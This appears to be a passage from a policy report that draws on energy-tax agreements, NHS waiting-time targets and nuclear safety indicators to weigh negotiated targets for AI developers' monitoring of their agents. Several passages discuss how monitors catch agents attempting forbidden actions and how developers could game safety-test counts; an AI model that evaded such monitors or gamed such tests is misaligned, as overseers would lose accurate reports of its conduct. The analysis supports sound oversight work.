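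This arrangement allows an unusually good test because some plants signed agreements while others paid the full tax. *The impact of a carbon tax on manufacturing* (Martin, de Preux and Wagner, 2014) compares the two groups using official data on individual plants from the levy's first three years. Plants chose whether to sign, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. The economists therefore used an eligibility rule that allowed only plants emitting certain pollutants covered by older environmental rules to sign. Before the levy, trends at eligible and ineligible plants had not differed significantly.

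The plants that paid the full tax cut their energy use per unit of output substantially more than the plants with agreements did, mostly by using less electricity. The economists found no significant effect of the full tax on jobs, revenue or plant closures, although their test could have missed small effects. So the government had given up an effective tax because it feared damage that the economists did not detect. A study it commissioned estimated the lost revenue at £366 million a year.

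The targets required little, on average an 11% improvement in energy efficiency between 2000 and 2010. Whether that was ambitious depended on which baseline forecast one believed.

| Forecast of improvement without the agreements | What the 11% target would add |
|---|---|
| 4.8% (the forecast behind the government's case) | 6.2 points |
| 9.5% (a forecast for all UK industry) | 1.5 points |
| 11.5% (a forecast for all UK industry, including the effect of the levy) | Less than nothing |

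The forecasts don't cover exactly the same companies, so the subtractions are rough. But all three were available by 2001, and officials who compared them would have had good reason to ask for more than 11%.

The results fit the higher forecasts better. By the end of 2002 the participating industries reported annual savings of 4.5 million tonnes of carbon, already above the 2010 target of 2.5 million. Much of the saving came from a collapse in steel production rather than from efficiency, though Martin and colleagues note that industries substantially exceeded their targets even with steel left out. The share of participants in compliance rose from 88% in the first period to 99% by the third.

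Industries had also negotiated favourable ways of measuring their progress. More than two thirds chose a starting year before 2000, some as early as 1990, so that they could count savings from long before the agreements existed. German industry's climate pledge had the same flaw. Some fast-growing companies in industries with a cap on total energy use negotiated a target per unit of output instead, because it was easier to meet.

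Ekins and Etheridge (2006), in *The environmental and economic impacts of the UK climate change agreements*, agree that the targets weren't stringent and that companies mostly met them well before they were due. But they judge the agreements much more positively overall, arguing that they had an "awareness effect" because negotiating and tracking a target made companies notice savings they had been overlooking. They estimate that the agreements did more for the environment than a flat tax with no discount would have.

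The two studies can't both be right about that last point, at least for the plants and years they share. Ekins and Etheridge relied on modelling and on results from the first target period. Martin and colleagues observed what plants did under each arrangement, so the energy use of the plants with agreements already includes any awareness effect. Those plants still did worse than the ones paying full tax. The awareness effect may well be real, but it was probably smaller than the effect of the tax the government gave up to get it.

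### Pledges and universities

England's Public Health Responsibility Deal, which the Department of Health launched in 2011, resembles the AI agreements more closely because it had no tax or penalty behind it. Food manufacturers, supermarkets, brewers and other companies signed pledges from a list, such as removing artificial trans fats from their products or printing health information on bottles. They reported their progress each year. Several health organisations, including the British Medical Association, refused to sign the alcohol part because they thought the industry had too much say in it.

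Knai, Petticrew and colleagues evaluated the food pledges in *Has a public–private partnership resulted in action on healthier diets in England?* (2015). They had no comparison group, so they read the companies' plans and progress reports and judged whether the Deal could have brought about each action or the company had already started it. They concluded that most signatories had probably committed to actions already under way, as in the earlier example of monitoring AI agents.

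Their parallel study of the alcohol pledges reached a similar conclusion. Of the signatories, 92% submitted a progress report in 2013 and 75% in 2014, but about 14% of the 2014 reports were identical to those from the year before. The researchers relied on judgement and may have been too harsh on some companies. A brewer, for example, might have started early because it expected the Deal. But the companies' reports contained very little evidence that the researchers were wrong.

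Universities are a useful contrast because they don't compete on price and governments provide much of their income. In 2012 the Dutch education ministry signed performance agreements with all its publicly funded universities and universities of applied sciences (which teach more vocational degrees), and tied about 7% of their teaching funding to them. The ministry required all institutions to report on the same core indicators, including dropout and completion rates. Institutions had some choice over how to measure quality, such as by student satisfaction or enrolment in honours programmes, and each proposed its own target levels. A review committee assessed the proposals at the start and the results at the end.

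Completion rates rose at the research universities but fell at the universities of applied sciences, where several institutions missed targets they had proposed themselves. This is evidence against the idea that organisations always negotiate targets they can easily meet. But these institutions may have missed their targets partly because they had tightened their standards after a scandal about diplomas that were too easy to earn. If so, a missed target was partly a sign of better education. The ministry made agreements with every institution at once, so there is no comparison group for estimating how completion rates would have changed without them.

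Ontario has signed Strategic Mandate Agreements with its universities and colleges since 2014. In the round that began in 2020, the province chose most of the indicators, such as graduation rates and graduates' earnings. Each institution decided within limits how much weight to give each indicator, so a university could put the most weight on those it expected to do well on. The province calculated target levels from each institution's own recent results, with some allowance for normal variation. This avoided negotiation over the levels, but it also meant that an excellent year made a university's later targets harder. The province postponed linking money to the results because of the pandemic, so the early years of the scheme provide little evidence of how strongly universities respond.

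### What negotiation is good for

Bargaining is still defensible because a regulator who writes a rule alone has the same gaps in knowledge and less chance to discover them. In the British case a tax did better than a target, but a tax has to apply to something measurable. Energy use is metered and priced by the unit, whereas nobody knows how to put a price on a unit of risk from an AI model.

Negotiation can also help both sides understand the problem. Officials who spend three months discussing monitoring with engineers should learn that "70% of activity" could mean 70% of tasks or 70% of the time that agents spend running, and which of the two leaves out the dangerous part. The developer may also learn which of its agents go unmonitored, if nobody in the company had added them up before. This is another case of the awareness effect, and it is a reason to hold the talks even if they produce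 a weak target.

Targets tailored to each organisation can also make sense. A university of applied sciences in Rotterdam, many of whose students are the first in their families to get a degree, shouldn't have to match the completion rate of a research university in Leiden. Among the Accord's signatories, Nvidia mainly sells chips and OpenAI mainly sells access to its models, so the same target could be trivial for one and irrelevant to the other. But tailoring also lets a company use any special circumstance to argue for an easier target, and the company knows its own circumstances best.

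Perhaps the strongest argument is that the data improve over time. A first round of reports may change almost nothing companies do but still give the government a consistent series of figures, which makes the second round of bargaining more equal. Gunasekar and Sarkar could study thirty years of performance at Indian state enterprises because those enterprises have to file annual accounts in a fixed format. The ratchet effect limits this benefit, because a company that expects officials to use its figures to justify a harder target will be careful about what it reveals. A government can reduce that fear by promising not to raise a target for a few years, if companies believe the promise.

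Governments can also gather information themselves. Li and Zhang (2018) studied a reform in China that strengthened government monitoring of state enterprises but not of other firms. They found that state enterprises afterwards paid less for their inputs and became more productive. VoxChina's *Does External Monitoring from the Government Improve the Performance of State-Owned Enterprises?*, a summary of research on the same question, uses the distance between a firm and the agency that oversees it to measure the cost of monitoring, and reports that costlier monitoring leads to more shirking. The benefit might not carry over in full to AI companies, because the government does not own them and so lacks an owner's right to demand their records and replace their managers.

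### What to find out before bargaining with an AI developer

To negotiate an agreement about monitoring, officials would need several facts, and a government testing institute like the American or British one could find out only some of them.

| Fact | Who has it now | Could a testing institute find it out? |
|---|---|---|
| How much agent activity the developer monitors today | The developer | Only if it can inspect the developer's internal systems |
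| How much it already plans to monitor, and by when | The developer | No |
| What further monitoring would cost | The developer, roughly | Partly, by building a monitor of its own |
| How often the monitor catches an agent that misbehaves | Possibly nobody | Yes, if the developer lets it run trials |
| How the developer compares with its rivals | Nobody in full | Yes, for anything it can test at every company |

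The institutes are best at the last two. They could have an agent attempt something forbidden a few hundred times and count how often the monitor raises the alarm. If it does so in 30% of attempts, a target of 85% coverage matters less than it seemed to, and officials should bargain over the monitor's quality instead. The American institute's 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards show that governments can do this kind of work. Officials with specialist staff are also better placed than the poorly paid evaluators the World Bank studied, who had to ask the companies for almost everything.

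The government's biggest advantage may be that it can compare companies. Shirley's twelve enterprises were monopolies, so nobody could check a manager's excuses against a competitor's results. Frontier developers do have competitors, and several of them face similar engineering problems. If one developer claims that 95% coverage would make its agents too slow to be useful, and another already covers 95%, officials can ask the first to explain the difference. This works only if officials question the companies separately. The Accord's signatories plan to coordinate through their industry group, which could produce better standards but could also lead all six to make the same modest proposal, leaving officials with nothing to compare it against.

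The additional effect of an agreement depends on what the developer would have done without it. Model evaluations can't show this because they measure only the current model. The evidence is in budgets, staffing plans and board papers, which the government would have to request. Documents dated before the talks began are preferable, because afterwards the company has a reason to write more modest plans. Without this evidence, the government may get a target like the December 2026 milestone on board meetings, which some companies might have held anyway.

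Even an honest plan would be an unreliable guide to what a developer will do. AI companies change direction within months, and a developer that intends to reach 90% might drop the project when a competitor releases a better model. An agreement to do what it already planned would therefore have some value, because it would make the plan harder to abandon. Officials could reasonably make a small concession for that, as long as they knew they were securing an existing plan and not getting additional action. If they saw the 90% plan before naming a figure, they could ask for 95%, ask for 90% six months sooner, or accept the plan and use their leverage on something the developer had no intention of doing.

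## How organisations behave once a number becomes a target

A demanding target may do little for safety, because staff who have to meet it will look for the easiest way to do so. Economists worked out in the early 1990s when this is likely to do harm. Much of the best evidence comes from England. Ambulance services there appear to have altered recorded response times to meet one target, but a target for emergency departments probably saved thousands of lives.

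### Counted and uncounted work

Around 1990 Americans were arguing about whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that the opponents could be right, and that a fixed salary could be better than a bonus even when the tests were accurate.

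In their model an employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure the results of only some of them, usually with some error. The worker earns a fixed sum plus a rate for each measured result. He divides his effort between the tasks to earn as much as he can, after allowing for the strain of the work and the risk of an unlucky measurement. In the main version, the strain depends only on his total effort, so an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on another. If the employer raises the rate for one task, the worker may work more overall, but he also takes hours away from the tasks that earn him nothing extra. Older models had only one task, so they missed this shift of effort between tasks.

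Suppose a safety team at an AI developer has 100 hours a month. It spends c hours on standard tests, which anyone can count, and u hours on an open-ended search for dangerous behaviour that no existing test covers. The value of its work is √c + 2√u. The square roots mean that each extra hour on a task adds less value than the one before, and the 2 makes search worth twice as much as testing for the same number of hours.

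An extra hour of testing adds about 1/(2√c) to the value, and an extra hour of search adds about 1/√u. If one is larger, the team can gain by moving time to that activity, so the best split is where they are equal. That happens when u is four times c, or 20 hours of tests and 80 hours of search. The value is then √20 + 2√80, or about 22.4.

Now suppose that managers start judging the team mostly on how many tests it runs, and that each test takes an hour.

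| Hours on tests | Hours on search | Tests reported | Value of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 22.4 |
| 30 | 70 | 30 | 22.2 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 21.2 |
| 80 | 20 | 80 | 17.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 10.0 |

A team that moves to 80 hours of tests and 20 of search reports four times as many tests, but the value of its work falls by a fifth. Someone who sees only the number of tests would think the team had improved greatly. A smaller shift, from 20 tests to 30, reduces the value by less than 1%, so mild pressure on a counted task may be harmless. The losses grow quickly once the uncounted task is short of hours.

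The example also assumes that the team was already using its time well. Suppose instead that it wasted half of its 100 hours and spent 10 on tests and 40 on search, for a value of 15.8. A target that got the team to work all 100 hours, with 80 on tests and 20 on search, would raise the value to 17.9, even though the split would be bad. A target can therefore both distort and improve an organisation's work, if the organisation had enough slack.

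Holmstrom and Milgrom show that rewarding one task makes less sense the harder it is to measure the other tasks competing for the same time. A fixed salary avoids the problem if people do a reasonable job without a bonus, as most teachers presumably do. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest splitting the work, so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. The safety team could have one group that runs tests and another that searches, with managers counting only the first group's output.

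This works as long as managers don't move people from the search group to the testing group. But under an agreement with a government, the managers also have a number to raise, so the government might need to ask how many people work on each task as well as how many tests they ran.

### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

The British economist Charles Goodhart formulated his law when writing about attempts to control inflation by controlling the money supply. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) quotes it from a 1984 book as saying that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it for control purposes". People change what they do when they know that someone will use the data to control them. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase.

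Bevan and Hood give the example of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistician later found that monitoring deaths at general practices would have identified him in 1988. But that calculation used records from a time when nobody monitored deaths this way. Shipman seems to have been able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion, so if he had known about the monitoring and its threshold, he would probably have kept the number of deaths below it.

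The American psychologist Donald Campbell stated his law in a 1970s essay on evaluating social programmes. He argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. Goodhart's law describes how the number becomes less informative, and Campbell adds that the work behind it can get worse too.

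A footnote in Holmstrom and Milgrom describes a case that fits both laws. In 1989 a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina improved her performance rating by giving her geography students answers to a statewide test of basic skills. The scores no longer measured what the students knew, and the students presumably learned less than they would have from an ordinary lesson.

Neither law predicts how quickly a number will lose its usefulness or how much it will keep. Those are empirical questions, and the British government in effect ran a very large experiment on them.

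### Public Service Agreements

In 1998 the new Labour government introduced Public Service Agreements (PSAs), which each department negotiated with the Treasury. The two sides settled the targets alongside the department's spending limits for the next three years (Hughes 2008, *Performance Budgeting in the UK*, International Monetary Fund). In return for promising results, the department got its money and, in principle, more freedom over how to use it.

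The agreements were far more detailed than anything AI developers have signed. Each set out a general aim, specific objectives and dated targets. A technical note gave the starting level, the data source and the official responsible for verifying the data. Where appropriate, it also gave the smallest change that would count as progress. Departments reported to Parliament at least twice a year.

The first round had far too many targets. Hughes counts more than 300 objectives and 600 targets, while the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *UK Public Service Agreements* puts the initial number of targets at about 250, so the two must be counting different things. The prime minister, Tony Blair, concentrated on the 25 that he thought mattered most politically. Later rounds cut the total to 160 in 2000, 130 in 2002 and 110 in 2004. In 2007 the government replaced those 110 targets with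 30 agreements that each covered several departments.

The last cut was smaller than it looks, because the 30 agreements had about 180 performance measures between them. Before the agreements came out, Talbot's *Slimming down the targets* (2007) pointed out that each would have a "delivery agreement" beneath it, in which all the main public bodies involved would sign up to their own targets. Talbot suspected the government might be moving the targets down a level and hoping nobody would notice.

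Hughes reports that only 15% of the 1998 targets were outcomes. Ministers had based many targets on election promises, such as cutting hospital waiting lists by 100,000, but the more common reason was a lack of consistent data on matters like survival rates for major diseases. By 2000 the share of outcomes was 68%, and in 2007 the government claimed it was 100%. This is mildly encouraging for the Accord, whose first milestones are all outputs, because a government can start with what it can count and move to outcomes later. But Britain made the change because the Treasury insisted on it in successive rounds and departments built new systems to collect the data.

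It is hard to tell whether the PSAs improved public services, because the government was increasing spending at the same time. Talbot thought the targets had helped direct the extra money well in some areas and less well in others. Reviewers disagreed about the system as a whole. The Institute for Government's *Performance art*, based on more than 100 interviews in 2008, found that changes made that April had improved the way government managed performance, partly by reducing micromanagement. But Pietro Micheli and Andy Neely, two academics quoted by the IBM Center for The Business of Government, concluded that the system had never consistently linked ministries to the people who delivered the services.

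The coalition government that took office in 2010 abandoned the PSAs. Its leaders, David Cameron and Nick Clegg, wrote that they wanted to replace targets from above with individual choice, competition, direct elections and transparency. Their argument was about who should control public services and did not depend on whether the targets had worked. The coalition seemed at first to be dropping the NHS waiting-time targets too, but it later reaffirmed them, according to *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, an LSE summary of Bevan's research.

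### How ambulance services and hospitals gamed their targets

The Treasury negotiated about ten health targets with the Department of Health, but the department imposed targets on ambulance services and hospitals. From 2001 the department also gave each of them a published annual rating, from zero to three stars, which combined about 50 kinds of targets into one score. Managers whose organisations scored badly faced public embarrassment and were more likely to lose their jobs. Bevan criticises the ratings from experience, having helped to develop them as a director at the health regulator.

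Bevan and Hood looked for three kinds of gaming that economists had found in Soviet industry:

- **Ratchet effects.** As in repeated bargaining, managers hold back to keep next year's target low.
- **Threshold effects.** Performance crowds around the target. Weak organisations improve, but strong ones can let their standards slip until they only just meet it.
- **Output distortions.** Staff reach the target at the expense of something it leaves out, such as quality.

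Officials can't easily set targets without discouraging good performance. If they base each organisation's target on its own past results, they encourage it to hold back, but if they set one target for everyone, the best organisations have no reason to stay ahead.

Ambulance services reported faster responses once a target affected their ratings, but they also found ways around it. Since 1996 they had been supposed to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening emergencies (Category A calls) within eight minutes. In 1999-2000 some services managed only 40%. The target then became an important part of the star ratings, and by the end of 2002-03 even the worst service was reporting nearly 70%.

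Some of that improvement was not real. Inspectors found evidence that a third of services had "corrected" their times. In accurate records, the number of responses should fall fairly smoothly with each extra minute. These records had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly suggested that staff had shortened times that were really between eight and nine minutes.

Services also had some control over what they were measuring. The share of emergency calls they classed as Category A ranged from under 10% to over 50%, and it was unclear from the rules when the clock started. Some patients in urgent need waited behind less serious cases that happened to fall into Category A.

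The target also had a threshold effect, since services aimed for 75% and not much more. Critics alleged that some had reached it by moving ambulance depots from the countryside into towns. That would put more patients within eight minutes of an ambulance, but people in villages would wait longer.

Emergency departments reported an even larger change. The share of patients who spent more than four hours there fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. Official figures for 2004-05 put 96% of patients within four hours, compared with 77% in a survey of patients. People do misjudge how long they have waited, but a gap of 19 points is large. The survey figure had been only 69% two years earlier, though, so waits had also shortened by patients' own account.

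Doctors, inspectors and researchers found several ways hospitals made their figures look better. Some brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring their performance. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of dealing with them within four hours, which stopped those ambulances from answering other calls. A separate target gave hospitals 12 hours to find a bed for each emergency admission, and some met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. HSJ (2007) reported that Les Mayhew and David Smith, two researchers at Cass Business School, also doubted the official results, partly on theoretical grounds.

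Family doctors had a target of seeing patients within 48 hours. In many cases, patients found that they could not book an appointment more than 48 hours ahead. A practice that refused such bookings would record no waits longer than two days, but patients who wanted a later appointment had to ring again nearer the time. The evidence is thin, since Bevan and Hood rely on a complaint that a voter made to Blair during the 2005 election campaign.

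The worst case they describe was at a hospital eye clinic. The hospital had a target for how long new patients waited for an appointment, but none for follow-up appointments. It met the target by cancelling and delaying follow-ups, and 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. The hospital's figures for new patients may still have been accurate. The case matches Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, with new patients as the counted task and existing patients as the uncounted one.

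The studies that Bevan and Hood cite found gaming in between 7% and 33% of the organisations examined. The lower figure comes from spot checks of waiting lists at 41 hospital trusts (the bodies that run hospitals), which found deliberate misreporting at three. The figures are rough because nobody was auditing the data systematically. Bevan and Hood conclude that reported performance improved dramatically, but that nobody knows how much of the improvement was genuine or how much got worse elsewhere.

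Some hospitals reported bad results voluntarily. St George's in London twice drew attention to failures in its own heart and lung transplant programme, and suspended the operations itself. But managers who see others gaming their figures without being caught may decide that candour puts them at too great a disadvantage. An AI developer that published an unflattering safety result would face a similar problem if its competitors published only good ones.

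An official who reads that a hospital has met its target can't tell from the report whether the hospital is doing well at everything. It may have neglected other work to meet the target, or met the target in a way that defeated its purpose. It may also have missed the target and altered the data.

### Evidence that the four-hour target helped patients

None of this settles whether patients were better or worse off overall. The best evidence that they were better off is Gruber and colleagues' study of the four-hour target, in which deaths within 30 days fell by an estimated 14% among patients whose waits the target affected. That is a fall of 0.4 percentage points, or about one in 250 affected patients. Gruber and colleagues calculate that in 2012-13 about 17,800 people survived for at least 30 days because of the target. The effect faded over the following year, so some of them gained only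 a few months.

Hospital staff seem to have rewritten few of the recorded times, although ambulance services had rewritten theirs. The economists looked at the last digit of each recorded wait, since waits should end in each digit from 0 to 9 about equally often if staff record minutes honestly. The pattern suggested that staff had miscoded fewer than 1% of records. Also, 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011-12, even though missing it could be expensive. If these hospitals had been willing to invent times on a large scale, they would probably have invented enough to meet the target.

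The target raised admissions as well as shortening waits, so either change could have reduced deaths. Among patients who left shortly before the deadline, the probability of admission rose by 4.6 percentage points, or about 12%. Perhaps the extra admissions saved lives and the shorter waits had no effect.

To separate the effect of shorter waits from that of extra admissions, the economists compared 36 groups of patients with different diagnoses. Sicker groups had larger reductions in waiting time but no larger increase in admissions, and deaths fell more among them. The economists also compared days when the hospital's wards were crowded with days when they weren't. On crowded days the target led to fewer extra admissions, but the effect on deaths was much the same. Both comparisons suggest that the shorter waits saved lives. Deaths from strokes and other conditions that need quick treatment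 fell, while deaths from cancer did not, which also fits this explanation. The economists call the evidence highly suggestive rather than proof.

The extra admissions look like gaming, since these patients received little additional treatment in hospital. Even including the cost of these admissions, the government spent about $43,000 on the target for each additional year of life, assuming the people saved lived one more year. That is well below the usual American benchmark of $100,000 and roughly at the top of the British range.

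The study covers patients who came to emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013, so it can't show how much the target helped a decade earlier, when most of the stories of gaming began. It also measures effects only for visits lasting between about three hours and six hours forty minutes. If a hospital took nurses from another ward to meet the target, any harm to patients there would not appear. Time spent in an ambulance outside might not appear either, because the data count time from when a patient enters the department.

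Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, looked for harm caused by a waiting-time target for hospitals in England. They distinguished between effort substitution, in which staff neglect work that nobody measures, and gaming, in which staff make the measured work look better than it is. Across all 155 hospital trusts, they found large improvements in waiting times between 2003 and 2006, and no evidence of any of the harmful side effects that people had predicted.

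Becker's Hospital Review describes a smaller study of 15 emergency departments over the same years. Admissions, deaths in the department and return visits within a week did not change. Return visits that led to an admission rose at first, then fell back to their starting level.

These findings conflict with Bevan and Hood's less than they appear to. Inspectors who find a row of ambulances outside a hospital have shown that gaming happens, but not how much it matters nationally. A statistical study of every hospital can show that average harm was not large, but it could miss serious harm at a few hospitals or harm that the data don't record. The eye clinic's patients would not appear in statistics on emergency care. The stable admissions in the 15 departments don't rule out Gruber and colleagues' result either, because the increase they found was among patients close to the deadline and would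 be much smaller as a share of all patients.

In *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*, Black (2022) argued against NHS England's plan to abolish the emergency department waiting-time target, which critics had called arbitrary and unrelated to patients' health. He cited a study of the dangers of long waits that used two years of complete official data.

The four-hour target probably did more good than harm, at least by 2011. Hospitals did game it, which cost money and may have led to deaths in a few cases. But many hospitals had been leaving patients to wait far too long, so they had plenty of room to improve.

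### When targets help

According to LSE's summary of Bevan's later research, targets backed by penalties can work if the indicator accurately measures something important and staff can't easily manipulate it. If officials can only find a proxy, gaming may ruin the target. The summary gives the example of policing, where pressure to meet targets can make the police perform worse.

It lists ambulance response times among the indicators that are hard to manipulate, although a third of ambulance services seem to have manipulated them. Perhaps these times are only harder to manipulate than other indicators. Ambulance staff have to lie deliberately to record nine minutes as eight, and the lie leaves a spike in the data that an inspector can find, whereas a provider can stop offering appointments for next week without lying.

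The four-hour target met the first condition well, because waiting is dangerous for some patients. It met the second fairly well. Hospitals had several ways to cheat, but patients know roughly when they arrived and left, so the official figures could be checked against a patient survey. The eye clinic's target also measured something important, and the hospital may have reported it accurately. But it was dangerous because it left out patients who depended on the same doctors' time. Before agreeing to a target, officials should therefore ask what other duties the people responsible for meeting it have.

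A target for reducing vehicle crime in Britain had fewer gaps of this kind. The Home Office aimed to cut it by 30% between 1998 and 2004, and the IBM Center for The Business of Government cites a fall of 46%. Because the target was an outcome, officials could reach it in any way that worked. They got carmakers to improve security, accredited car parks with good protection and ran advertisements telling owners to be more careful. Some of the fall might have happened anyway as people replaced old cars with new ones that were harder to steal, so these measures probably caused less than the full 46%.

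The British government's target of 100,000 coronavirus tests a day by the end of April 2020 was flawed in two ways. The number of tests is a poor measure of how many people stay healthy, and the government that had to meet the target also decided what counted as a test. According to the Institute for Government, it reached 100,000 only by encouraging tests for low-priority cases and by reclassifying what it counted.

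An AI developer could meet a target for the number of safety tests it runs by splitting one test into ten or repeating an easy test every night.

Bevan and Hood suggest making targets harder to game by leaving some uncertainty about how officials will check them. Drivers may know where a speed camera is without knowing whether it is switched on. If hospitals hadn't known which weeks counted, they could not have brought in extra staff just for those weeks. A government that tests AI models could agree in advance on the kinds of attack it will try, but keep the exact prompts secret until it has the results. The developer could reasonably object that it can't dispute a test it hasn't seen, so the government would have to show it the prompts afterwards and write new ones for the next round.

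## Measuring safety when serious accidents are rare

A hospital has so many long waits that it can tell within weeks whether they are becoming more common. Nuclear plants and oil refineries can't measure the risk of a serious accident this way, because such accidents are so rare that a dangerous plant can go decades without one.

### What a clean record shows

Statisticians use the rule of three to judge a record with no accidents. If none has occurred in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the accident rate is about 3/n. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no accidents in n trials would be less than 5%.

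The rule follows from a short calculation. If trials are independent and each has a probability p of an accident, the chance of no accidents in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is close to e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3.

Suppose a group of reactors has run for 100 reactor-years without damage to a core, the part that holds the fuel. That record rules out only damage rates above about 3 in 100 per reactor-year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a goal of 1 in 10,000, so that limit is about 300 times the goal.

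| True rate of core damage per reactor-year | Chance of a clean record over 100 reactor-years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (the goal) | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 37% |
| 3 in 100 | 5% |

Reactors with an accident rate ten times the goal would therefore still have a clean record nine times out of ten. Bringing the bound down to the goal would take 30,000 clean reactor-years, or more than 300 years for the 95 reactors now operating in the United States. Even this assumes that all the reactors have the same constant accident rate.

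The true rate may be far lower than the bound, which is an upper limit rather than an estimate of the risk. A clean record alone is too little evidence to narrow the range further, so anyone who wants to know more has to measure something that happens more often.

Safety engineers distinguish between lagging and leading indicators. A lagging indicator counts harm that has already occurred, such as deaths, injuries or radioactive releases. A leading indicator describes the state of the safeguards, such as how often a backup generator fails to start when staff test it. Some indicators are both, such as a small gas leak, which is a harm in itself and may also be a warning of an explosion.

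### Indicators that are almost always green

Since 2000, American nuclear operators have reported a public set of indicators to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) every quarter. The arrangement resembles a negotiated agreement. The NRC's *Plant Summaries* describes the reports as voluntary, and the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association, publishes the guidance on what to count. According to the NRC's *Performance Indicator Program Evaluation*, a staff review of the results for 2005, both the industry and the regulator must generally agree to changes.

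In 2005 the set had 15 indicators, not counting those for security. Operators reported, among other things, how often a reactor shut down unexpectedly, how long backup power was unavailable, how much coolant leaked and how reliably the warning sirens worked. Each result gets a colour, from green through white and yellow to red. For the indicators on shutdowns and safety equipment, the NRC used data from 1995 to 1997 to set the green limit at a level about 5% of plants would exceed.

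Far fewer plants exceeded it. Across all the indicators, the share of results worse than green fell from 1.18% in 2000 to 0.34% in 2005. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined more than 30,000 indicator reports from 2001 to 2005. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006) found only 156 outside green, and none were yellow or red. Four of the 15 indicators were green every time, and 46 of the 103 plants reported only green results. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, reports that the average yearly number of non-green results was 86% lower in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014.

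The industry's explanation is that plants are well run. Several plant managers told GAO that they watch the thresholds closely and often fix a problem well before an indicator turns white, which is what a target should make them do. Other evidence suggests that safety has improved over the long run. King counts about half as many unplanned shutdowns a year since 2020 as in the scheme's first five years. Precursors, which are equipment failures or disruptions that could have led to core damage, have fallen by about 60% in 25 years.

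But the early results improved suspiciously fast. Plants crossed from green to white 37 times in 2000 and 10 times in 2001. They are unlikely to have become so much safer in a year, and GAO found no strong trend in the number of problems that inspectors reported between 2001 and 2005. The NRC's staff accepted that better performance explained some of the fall in non-green results, but doubted that the indicators could reveal when a plant's performance was declining.

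One indicator seems to have become less useful once operators started reporting it. It counts events that could have stopped an important safety system from working, even if nothing broke. In 1999 the NRC tested it on past data, and it identified every plant on the agency's watch list. After the scheme began, operators reported potential failures less consistently, and their totals were lower than those a national laboratory compiled from the plants' own event reports. Industry reviewers blamed confusing rules, and they may have been right, but the pattern would also fit Goodhart's law.

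Green could also be misleading. Inspectors at one plant told GAO that its warning system for nearby residents had always been reported as green, although it didn't always work properly.

The industry resisted attempts to tighten the thresholds. The limit for unplanned shutdowns was three per 7,000 hours of operation, because the average reactor ran for about 7,000 hours a year in the mid-1990s. By 2005 the average was about 7,950 hours, and the NRC staff proposed using that number instead. A plant with three shutdowns in 7,500 hours would have gone from green to white. The industry opposed the change because it would have demanded better performance than the regulator had accepted in the 1990s, and argued more generally that moving thresholds could amount to "ratcheting" plants beyond the agreed levels.

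### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

On 5 March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were repairing a nozzle on the reactor vessel's lid when the nozzle tipped over. They investigated and found a hole of 20 to 30 square inches where acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining was left to hold in the high-pressure coolant. The lining held, although it wasn't designed for that purpose.

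Operators add boron to the coolant water to help control the nuclear reaction, and coolant leaking from a cracked nozzle left boric acid on the lid. The most relevant indicator was therefore the coolant leak rate. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, the plant's unexplained leakage stayed below 0.5 gallons a minute, the limit for a green rating, for as long as the new scheme had been in force.

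The leak had reached 0.8 gallons a minute before the scheme began. Had the indicator existed then, it would have turned white and the NRC would have done an extra inspection. That inspection might have found the corrosion, though the main cause of the high reading was a change to the pipework on some relief valves. After workers reversed the change, the rate fell to between 0.1 and 0.3 gallons a minute and stayed there until the shutdown in 2002.

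A stricter limit might not have helped much, because tests had shown that boric acid could eat through about four inches of steel a year at a leak rate too small for a plant's instruments to measure directly. The indicator could therefore be accurate and green while the lid was corroding.

There were many other signs. Boric acid clogged the air coolers around the reactor so badly that staff cleaned them 17 times between November 1998 and May 1999, and another 11 times before the shutdown. Filters that normally lasted a month sometimes needed changing daily. They contained fine rust, which meant steel was corroding somewhere. Staff also found boric acid on the lid during three refuelling shutdowns in a row.

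The NRC's own inspectors at the plant knew most, if not all, of this information by the spring of 2000, but they didn't put it together. The senior inspector learned about the acid on the lid that year but didn't follow it up or tell his supervisor. Managers at the regional office were preoccupied with plants they considered worse. The NRC regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer and spent much less time on such plants in its review meetings, so the plant's good reputation made a serious problem harder to find.

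The task force suggested considering a new indicator for leaks that a plant had found but not fixed, covering their number, size and duration. A joint group of regulators and industry representatives later decided this was probably not feasible. The group agreed instead that the existing indicator should track changes in unexplained leakage over time.

### What inspectors add

The NRC always intended to use inspections alongside the indicators. It stations inspectors at every plant and sends specialists to examine particular systems. Inspectors rate each problem by how much it adds to the risk of an accident, using the same four colours. The NRC then combines their findings with the indicators to place each plant in one of five categories, and plants in the worse categories get more inspections.

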